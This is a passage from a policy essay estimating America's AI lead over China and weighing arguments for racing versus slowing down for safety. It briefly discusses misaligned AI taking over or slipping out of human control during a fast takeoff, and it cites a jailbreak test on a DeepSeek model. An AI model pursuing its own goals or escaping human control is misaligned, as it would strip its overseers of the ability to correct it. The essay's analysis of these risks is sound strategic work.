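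Agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was strong, make up 58% of the first index. Epoch's index adjusts for how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, so it is probably the better guide to general capability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but those benchmarks included no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. The figure of 5.3 months is also imprecise, because K3's score was preliminary and its 90% confidence interval was as wide as nearly four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

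Chinese models also do better on tests whose questions are public. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, Hindustan Times reports. He suspects that Chinese developers fit their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the agency judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The agency is not a neutral judge, and its claim that the gap was widening conflicted with the Artificial Analysis index, which showed a steady gap. But Tveit Ihle's separate finding makes the eight-month figure easier to believe.

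Several of the shorter estimates compare open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open, and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models and estimated the gap at 4.4 months using METR's task horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. When the best open model is Chinese, the best Chinese model of any kind is at most that far behind. Epoch's four months can be consistent with its average of seven, because the shorter figure covers only 2026, when the gap was unusually narrow.

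Nearly all these measurements start from the day a model went on sale, which probably understates the lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Measurements based on public releases can therefore start up to three and a half months late. Chinese developers also hold models back, but apparently for less time, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

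| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model of each country, long-run average | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Private tests | 8–10 months |
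| US government centre, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

Six or seven months seems a reasonable central estimate for the American lead over China in publicly released models in late 2026. The lead in what developers have internally is probably closer to eight or nine months.

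### What the compute advantage should be worth

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, approached the question from the other end and asked how large a lead America's chips ought to produce. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, it has three steps:

1. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even if we count what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
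2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, which leaves a lead of 6.5.

The result is close to Epoch's measurement. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 months ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. Distillation is therefore worth two doublings, which explains why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

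The second step assumes that every doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead, and that the two countries have equally good algorithms. If a doubling is worth 3.25 months, American developers are improving as fast as if their compute were growing about 13-fold a year. If their actual compute grows fourfold a year, better algorithms and data have to contribute a further factor of about 3.2. That is believable, but the estimated lead depends heavily on this factor. If it were 16, total progress would be equivalent to 64-fold growth in compute a year. A doubling would then be worth only two months, and America's chips would imply a lead of eight months instead of 13.

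The 16-fold ratio also compares two groups of companies, whereas a single company trains each model. The AI Futures Project once explained that a fivefold national advantage might yield a lead of only three to six months because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. American companies also have more paying customers to serve, which leaves a smaller share of their chips for research. If the best-equipped American developer had only four times the research compute of its Chinese counterpart, the same conversion would give a lead of 6.5 months even without distillation. This possibility weakens the agreement between the Institute's result and Epoch's measurement as evidence for the role of distillation.

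A company can waste a very large advantage in chips for a while, as Google did. Each of America's technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Yet scaling01 found that in July Google was behind the best Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index. That index overstates how good Chinese models are, and Google had moved back ahead by November.

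The 13-month estimate may also be too low. Epoch's Anson Ho argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to discover better algorithms faster than those with more, because the experiments needed to find them require chips. If American companies are ahead in algorithms as well, China would be more than 13 months behind without outside help. The estimate helps show which quantities matter, but it could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

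### How much China gains from American models

Distillation lets a follower skip the most expensive part of training. American companies spend more than half their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, Hindustan Times reports. A model trained this way may have to try a problem many times before it succeeds. A Chinese developer can avoid the failed attempts by training its own model on the American model's successful answers.

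Chinese companies clearly do this on a large scale. Anthropic says that five of them collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil that developer's model. To cut China off, American companies would therefore have to stop nearly every distillation campaign.

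It is much harder to estimate how many months distillation takes off the American lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without it, which is close to the Institute for Progress's figure. The clearest experiments, however, involve small models. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A Chinese frontier model may gain less, because it is closer in size and ability to the American model it learns from. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is a fairly mundane way of cleaning up and improving existing data, and that the campaigns Anthropic first described probably had a very mixed impact.

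China also learns from American companies in other ways. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical developers, one of which waits a few months, buys the same training data and practice tasks for a tenth of the price, and gets the same model. Epoch AI adds that researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct each other's methods from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers quickly produced their own. Taking all these channels into account, ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had to work alone.

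Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and block accounts that seem to be harvesting it, which provides a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation is worth 6.5 months and the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards a year as the old data lose their value. If the lead is still around seven months in late 2027, distillation probably mattered less than the Institute for Progress thought.

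The defences may not hold, though. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign accounts, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new measures. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding skills, because the customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Chinese developers seem to have copied coding more than any other skill, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

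### How long China would need to catch up

China may need longer than its current lag to reach today's American frontier. Epoch, for example, put open models four months behind closed ones, a gap of 8 points on its index. Moonshot has been gaining about 13.8 points a year on scaling01's trend line, so it would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

Those seven months assume that American companies keep releasing better models for Moonshot to learn from. If they stopped, catching up would take longer still. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out how much longer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the follower's speed as

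*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the distance to the leader and *δ* is the fraction of that distance that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, *G* shrinks and so does the help the follower gets from it. Near the end the follower has to rely almost entirely on its own research.

Suppose that *a* stays constant and that the distance is *G*₀ when the leader stops. Let *u* = *δG*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. Gan's first result is that the follower catches up after

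*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives Gan's second result:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

It is easier to think in terms of *s*, the share of the follower's speed that comes from diffusion, which equals *u*/(1 + *u*). Then 1 + *u* is 1/(1 − *s*), and the ratio becomes

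catch-up time ÷ lead = −ln(1 − *s*) / *s*

For *s* = 0.5, *u* is 1, and both formulas give 1.39. As *s* approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1.

| Lead | No diffusion | Half of progress from diffusion | 81% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8.2 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12.3 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.5 months |

If a follower is six months behind and gets half its speed from the leader's help, it would need a little over eight months to reach the leader's current level as that help gradually shrinks. It would need twelve months if all the help ended at once.

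Gan's example has a lead of six months, a catch-up time of twelve months and a diffusion share of 81%, but none of these figures was measured. Gan took the first two from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calculated the share that would make them consistent, so citing the 81% as evidence that China needs a year would be circular. The share is also sensitive to the inputs. In the constant-speed formula, a catch-up time of twelve months implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

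The Institute for Progress's estimate provides a rough outside check. If China would be 13 months behind without distillation, it should reach today's American frontier through its own work in about 13 months, provided its compute grows as fast as America's did. Copying could only shorten that. With a lead of 6.5 months, the catch-up time would be between 6.5 and 13 months, corresponding to a diffusion share between zero and about 80%. A year is therefore possible but near the top of the range, and nine months may be a safer guess.

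A follower's chips matter more than how far it is behind the leader. In Gan's fuller model, where progress accelerates, a follower with a six-month lag and as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. For the same reason, if a follower keeps adding chips while the leader waits, the time it needs to catch up shrinks every month.

### Whether the lead is growing or shrinking

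Some projections made in the summer of 2026 had China overtaking the United States, but the result depended on the measure used. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines had Moonshot passing Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group passing American ones late that year. Mozilla calculated that the task horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close a 4.4-month gap in about eleven months. On Epoch's index, scaling01 found no date at which the Chinese and American trend lines would cross.

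Gan's equation gives a good reason to distrust the graphs that do cross. A follower that advances by copying moves quickly when it is far behind and slows down as it approaches the leader. Rapid catching up is what we should expect from such a follower, and it says little about whether the follower could take the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. He banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly on the grounds that this would at best keep closing the gap and make it hard to get ahead, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. (Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.)

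By November the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had widened again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. The US Commerce Department had made it harder for Asian data centres to rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases as a result. On 16 November Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. A few months of widening are as poor a basis for extrapolation as the few months of narrowing before them. But the causes of the recent change are known and likely to last at least a year or two if Washington keeps enforcing its rules.

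Anthropic claims that if the United States and its allies stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into months gives a lead of 13 months with no distillation and the present 16-fold American advantage in compute. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Without them, China would have a third as much compute and the American advantage would rise to 48-fold, which converts to a lead of about 18 months. A 24-month lead would require roughly a 170-fold advantage.

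The lower half of Anthropic's range is possible, but the upper half looks optimistic. Even 18 months would require near-perfect enforcement, and chips already in China would keep working. A lead of nine to twelve months in 2028 seems a more realistic hope. That lead could also disappear quickly. A rival that stole a leading model's weights would have that model the same day, though it would still need compute to run the model widely and improve it. After 2030, much depends on how fast China learns to make its own chips.

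### Leads between American companies

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much smaller than the gap between either of them and China. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found the two companies on almost the same path. On Epoch's index, Anthropic was improving faster, by 25 points a year compared with OpenAI's 14.3, but its rate fell to 18.1 without Mythos Preview, a model whose score scaling01 had to estimate.

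Other American companies are further back. In June the Chinese model GLM 5.2 ranked above Google's Gemini on the Artificial Analysis list, so the American lead then belonged to only two or three developers. If the government had slowed only those developers, the country could have lost its lead even while other American companies worked at full speed.

Each month of lead over a domestic rival also gives the leader less time than a month of lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic both have enormous amounts of compute and do strong research of their own, so neither depends heavily on diffusion from the other. In Gan's formula, this means *s* is low and the catch-up time is close to the lead. If one of them stopped, the other would probably catch up within weeks or a few months.

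### What a month is worth during takeoff

The value of any of these leads depends on how much AI improves in a month, which could change dramatically during takeoff. Gan describes an 18-month takeoff on a capability scale that runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. For a given amount of compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start. Research capacity from additional chips also doubles every year, so it is 2.8 times as large after 18 months. Together, these make capability rise about 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

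Solving Gan's equation for the leader gives the following path:

| Months since takeoff began | Capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 1 |

The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A follower that stays six months behind is at 0.29 when the leader finishes at 1, so the gap between them has grown about twelvefold, from about 0.06 when takeoff began to 0.71. If the follower's progress follows Gan's diffusion equation, it gets more help as the gap grows and reaches a little over a third. A domestic competitor one month behind would be at 0.75.

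This pattern depends on Gan's assumption that progress accelerates. If capability rose steadily over the same 18 months, the follower would be two-thirds of the way along when the leader finished. The length of takeoff is also an assumption, again from the AI Futures Project, and a six-month lead would matter less in a longer takeoff. It is also unclear what the numbers on the scale mean outside a laboratory. An AI at 0.29 has already automated machine-learning engineering and might be capable enough to carry out a devastating cyberattack or to deter one.

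A follower that stays six months behind also reaches the top of the capability scale six months after the leader. Even the fastest takeoff therefore gives the leader only a temporary advantage, unless the leader can use those months to do something its rival cannot later undo.

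## The argument that short timelines make a lead worth racing for

Reaching transformative AI a few months before a rival is very valuable if the winner can turn those months into a lasting advantage, and people who favour racing think it can. Their argument has five premises.

| Premise | Does it depend on the timeline? |
|---|---|
| 1. Transformative AI will arrive within two to six years. | Yes, entirely. |
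| 2. Today's leader will still be ahead when it arrives. | Yes. China has less time to build its own chip industry. |
| 3. Arriving first, even by months, gives a lasting advantage. | Indirectly. An early arrival probably means a faster takeoff, but factories, weapons and nuclear deterrence matter too. |
| 4. A rival's victory would be much worse than one's own. | Hardly at all. |
| 5. Racing raises the chance of winning by more than it raises the risk of catastrophe, given how bad each outcome would be. | Partly. A leader whose position is already secure gains little from extra speed. |

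According to Mateusz, who analysed a similar argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, advocates usually defend the conclusion and leave most of the premises implicit. That makes it easy to treat a short timeline as if it were enough to justify racing.

### Who has argued for racing

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", which he said OpenAI could match only with billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for five times as much military spending on AI and tighter controls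 on chipmaking equipment.

The argument from short timelines became influential under President Biden, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among officials and their advisers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Officials responded mainly by restricting China's access to chips, so they did more to keep the US lead than to race.

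Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid takeoff, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. But he wanted a "healthy lead" partly so that the United States could use some of it for safety work during takeoff, instead of going at full speed throughout, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

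Later in 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz says that the journalist Garrison Lovely checked its report and found no evidence in it that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

The Trump administration also talks about a race, but several of its officials and advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country in that kind of race wants to sell its chips abroad. The administration has allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China under certain conditions, though it has since promised tighter restrictions. Officials who expected a decisive contest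 within a few years would have had a strong reason to block those shipments.

Other members of the administration have made broader claims. Vice President Vance argued in Paris that only American leadership could "safeguard American AI", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Trump made the simplest claim, that "whoever wins AI wins". None of these claims includes a date, and a short timeline adds little to them unless arriving first is decisive.

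### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic expects transformative AI soon. Its paper *2028* assumes that such systems will have arrived by that year and compares two outcomes. In one, the United States and its allies have enforced their chip controls and stopped distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, China is only a few months behind, adopts AI faster than the United States and uses it to break into critical infrastructure around the world.

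Anthropic wants governments to close loopholes in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote American exports. It rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line. It also argues that a close contest would itself be dangerous, because companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

This is a better argument than the one for speed, since a country can hold a rival back without cutting its own safety work. But a longer lead over China would not remove all the pressure to race. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, and neither company would gain time against the other if China fell further behind. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is also still growing in 2028, which suggests that American developers have not used it to slow down. Amodei's later proposal to limit the pace in the United States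 as well would fix both problems if the government applied the limit to every leading company.

The paper also gives one of the fuller defences of the claim that a rival's victory would be worse. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that limit. Chinese developers also seem to take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

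These are good reasons for Americans to prefer an American lead, but they do not make an American victory safe. Rendall and colleagues note that a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States. And which country wins matters little if the winner loses control of its AI.

### What would make a few months decisive

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, used it to mean enough superiority for "complete world domination", which takes more than being much stronger than one's opponents. Mateusz gives the examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was far more powerful than its enemies but still failed to get the governments it wanted. These examples show that military superiority does not guarantee control of a country. But both wars were limited, so they are weak evidence of what a superpower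 could do if its survival were at stake.

A lead of months becomes decisive only if takeoff is fast enough to open a large gap in capability. The leader then has to turn its better AI into some means of overpowering its rival, and build and use that means before the rival catches up. It also has to keep control of its own AI throughout.

A lead may have to be very large to be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. AI at level 30 might overpower a country whose AI is at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could overpower a country at level 29. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, a follower six months behind is only about a third of the way up the scale when the leader reaches the top. A decisive gap is therefore at least conceivable if takeoff is that fast.

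A fast takeoff also makes loss of control more likely, because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. If people lose control of the AI, no country has a decisive advantage. Racing advocates argue that a fast takeoff makes a short lead valuable, but it also raises the risk that nobody will be able to use that lead.

### What a nuclear-armed rival could do

The hardest problem for the racing argument is that China has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon examines this problem in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why even North Korea, with its tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. To dominate such a country, the leader in AI would have to destroy its nuclear weapons before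 it could launch them, or build an almost perfect defence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) likewise treats the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation as a condition of any decisive military advantage.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all of them. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance against each target. It could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, so its leaders would have to trust an untested estimate.

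The defender also has many ways to respond. It could add decoys, isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in large lakes where enemy vessels can't follow. If the attacker built a good missile defence, the defender could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

Fearon is convincing about AI that is somewhat better than today's, but less so about superintelligence. He admits that he doesn't know what a country could do about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be probable. They may be right, but an advocate of racing needs more than that, because nobody can be confident that superintelligence would disarm China within seven months if nobody can describe how it would do so.

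Some of these countermeasures would take years to build, so a country facing a fast takeoff might have to rely on the submarines and launchers it already had. That makes the leader's position stronger than it would be in a slow takeoff, although those forces were designed to survive a surprise attack.

A country that saw itself falling behind could also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies reach only level 2 or 3 on a widely used five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They think no quick fix lasting a few months could bring the companies to level 4 or 5. A short timeline makes theft a bigger problem because takeoff might begin before companies had secured their models.

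A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, give reasons to doubt that a government would go so far. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless would be reckless. But an attack becomes more likely if one country is visibly in a runaway takeoff, which is when the leader would expect its advantage to appear. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear that a rival could soon disarm them might be enough to make them strike.

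### How long military use takes

Anthropic claims in *2028* that a government could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". This is believable for software. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker with sole access to the same model could presumably have exploited many of those bugs just as quickly.

Physical weapons take longer. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions, and the armed forces then have to learn to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite earlier research suggesting that countries rarely turn general-purpose technologies into military dominance quickly. They add that slow progress in robotics could delay the manufacture of new weapons.

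The military uses of AI most likely to neutralise a nuclear arsenal would take longer to put in place than some others. Tracking every submarine or intercepting every missile would need a vast amount of new equipment. A cyberattack on nuclear control systems could come much sooner, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up almost at once with a physical strike or the overthrow of the government.

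Even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for looks short compared with the time it takes to build such forces. TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona took about five years to start production. A lead of months could be long enough if AI also made construction and manufacturing many times faster, but that would require a takeoff that extended well beyond software.

### What the winner would do next

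In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what would happen next if the United States built AGI a year before China and China's leaders responded with a crash programme of their own. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale or bomb their data centres, but either would risk nuclear war. It could share its technology in return for cooperation, but it could have offered that without a race. Or it could have a year of very fast economic growth before China caught up.

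Gwern compares a lead in AI with the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union during that time, but there was never any real prospect that the government would do it. The monopoly therefore did not prevent a Soviet bomb. AI might be different, because a lead in AI can help its holder make further advances in a way that a stock of bombs cannot. But the historical case suggests that a country with an advantage may not be willing to use it.

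*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other questions an advocate would need to answer, such as which weapons would be decisive and whether persuasion and propaganda could achieve the same result without force. It also raises the possibility that an AI with its own goals would be a poor tool for national strategy.

Racing advocates have offered some plans for using a lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its superiority to negotiate an international safety regime. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Bargaining of this kind doesn't require complete dominance, so the plans could work even if a decisive strategic advantage is out of reach. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed that China would not attack first and that the US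 government would care enough about safety to insist on the regime. Both gaps are serious, particularly the second, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in such a regime.

More modestly, the winner could use the extra months for defence, by repairing its software, protecting its nuclear forces and making sure that nobody else could dominate it. This would be worth a lot, but a country could do it without being first, as long as it didn't fall so far behind that a rival could disarm it. Defence is therefore a strong reason to stay near the front, but only a weak reason for a country already in front to go faster.

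### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum initially accept that AGI is near and would give its owner a decisive advantage. They still conclude that racing is against a country's own interests. They describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- misaligned AI takes over;
- the people who control AI use it to dominate everyone else;
- a country starts a war to prevent its rival from winning;
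- a series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses;
- people gradually hand power to AI systems that each do what their users want.

Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. The other dangers also require laws, treaties and changes to institutions, which governments can't speed up at will.

Racing leaves less time for technical safety work as well. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities also lose much of their value if a developer will carry on regardless of the results.

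Supporters of speed can reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research. This is a good argument against stopping too early. It is weaker once very capable models exist, because slowing down then would give researchers more time to work with them.

They can also reply that the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a table of payoffs. After they have adjusted it for the risks of racing and for their doubts about decisive advantage, the table looks like this:

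| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

On these numbers, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the chance that the rival races is *p* if we hold back and *q* if we race. Then holding back is worth 3 − 3*p* on average and racing is worth 3 − 2*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is more than one and a half times *p*. If *p* is 20%, for example, racing is a mistake if it raises the rival's chance of racing above 30%. If *p* is more than two-thirds, racing is always better.

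Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the threshold is only an illustration. They also suggest that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination. If a race between the two countries made extinction likely enough, its payoff could fall below 0, and holding back would be right even against a rival certain to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason to expect both sides to race. If a catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it, it doesn't affect either country's choice between racing and slowing down, but the fear of coming second still does. This is plausible if the danger is the same however fast either country goes. If haste increases the danger, a country also makes itself safer by slowing down, which gives it a reason not to race.

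Sarah Kreps, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, gives a different argument for speed. She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when countries can't judge each other's capabilities and may panic. Getting through it quickly could therefore make war less likely. But Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is two to six years away, the period is already much shorter, so speeding up would save less time. Her argument also requires rivals to be able to see each other's progress, which countries in a race have reasons to hide.

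In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He strongly opposes unrestrained competition, partly because he expects so little time to prepare. He thinks competition has already affected safety. Developers used to hold some models back for many months, whereas outside testers now often get days or weeks to test new ones. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

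### When the argument works

The comparison in the fifth premise can be written as an inequality. Racing is worthwhile if

*w* × *d* × *H* > *c* × *C*

Here *w* is how much racing raises the chance of arriving first, *d* is the chance that arriving first is decisive, and *H* is the harm if the rival dominates. *c* is how much racing raises the chance of a catastrophe such as loss of control, and *C* is the harm it would do.

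A short timeline may raise *d*, because it probably comes with a faster takeoff. But it limits *w*, since a leader who is already likely to win has little to gain from going faster. Will, who co-wrote the Forethought note, gave the United States a 95% chance of winning if AI research is fully automated in 2027. Racing could then raise that chance by at most five percentage points. He also gave a 90% chance that some country would gain a decisive advantage, which reduces the maximum benefit to 4.5 points. If losing control would be twice as bad as Chinese domination, racing would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of losing control by less than 2.25 points.

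For 2035 his guesses were 80% and 75%, so the most that racing could gain is 15 points. A later date leaves more room to improve the odds, although racing in 2026 might have little effect on the outcome nine years later. He presumably also assumed that the United States would keep going at about its present pace. A long pause could lower its odds by far more than five points, which is a reason not to pause for long but doesn't justify going faster.

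The racing argument is strongest when several other things are true as well:

- The rival is so close that a small loss of speed would cost the leader its place.
- Takeoff is fast enough for a few months to produce a very large gap.
- The leader can keep its models from being stolen and has a workable plan for using its advantage without starting a nuclear war.
- The rival will race whatever the leader does.
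- Going faster adds little to the risk of losing control.

The United States does not meet most of these conditions today. It is six or seven months ahead in released models, its companies probably can't stop a determined state from stealing their models, and the plans for using a victory remain vague. If China caught up, the case for speed would be stronger, but theft, nuclear retaliation and loss of control would still be problems. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2029 can therefore reject racing and still want to protect the American lead.

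## The argument that short timelines make a lead worth spending on safety

Some people favour slowing down for the same reason that others favour racing, which is that they expect short timelines. If transformative AI is two to six years away, researchers have little time left to learn how to control it, so each extra month adds a lot to what they will know when it arrives. A country that is ahead can take some extra months because its rival cannot overtake it straight away. On this view, safety work is the best use of that time.

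Short timelines alone don't show that a lead is worth spending on safety. Today's safety methods must also be inadequate, since otherwise developers would have little to fix with the extra time. Companies or governments must be able to bring about the slowdown, and it must not let a less cautious developer take the lead. Most importantly, people must use the time well. If a country slows down for six months and learns nothing, it loses part of its lead without reducing the danger.

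### Whether people would use the time well

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI, but Amodei is optimistic. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Anthropic's recent work gives some idea of what a slowdown can achieve. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that the company will delay preparing a new AI model by at least six weeks. It also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of specialists to security projects, is transferring more than 100 others, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This should make its models harder to steal. It is much weaker evidence about whether the next model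 will have the goals its developers intend, and nobody has a comparable count of problems found and fixed in that area.

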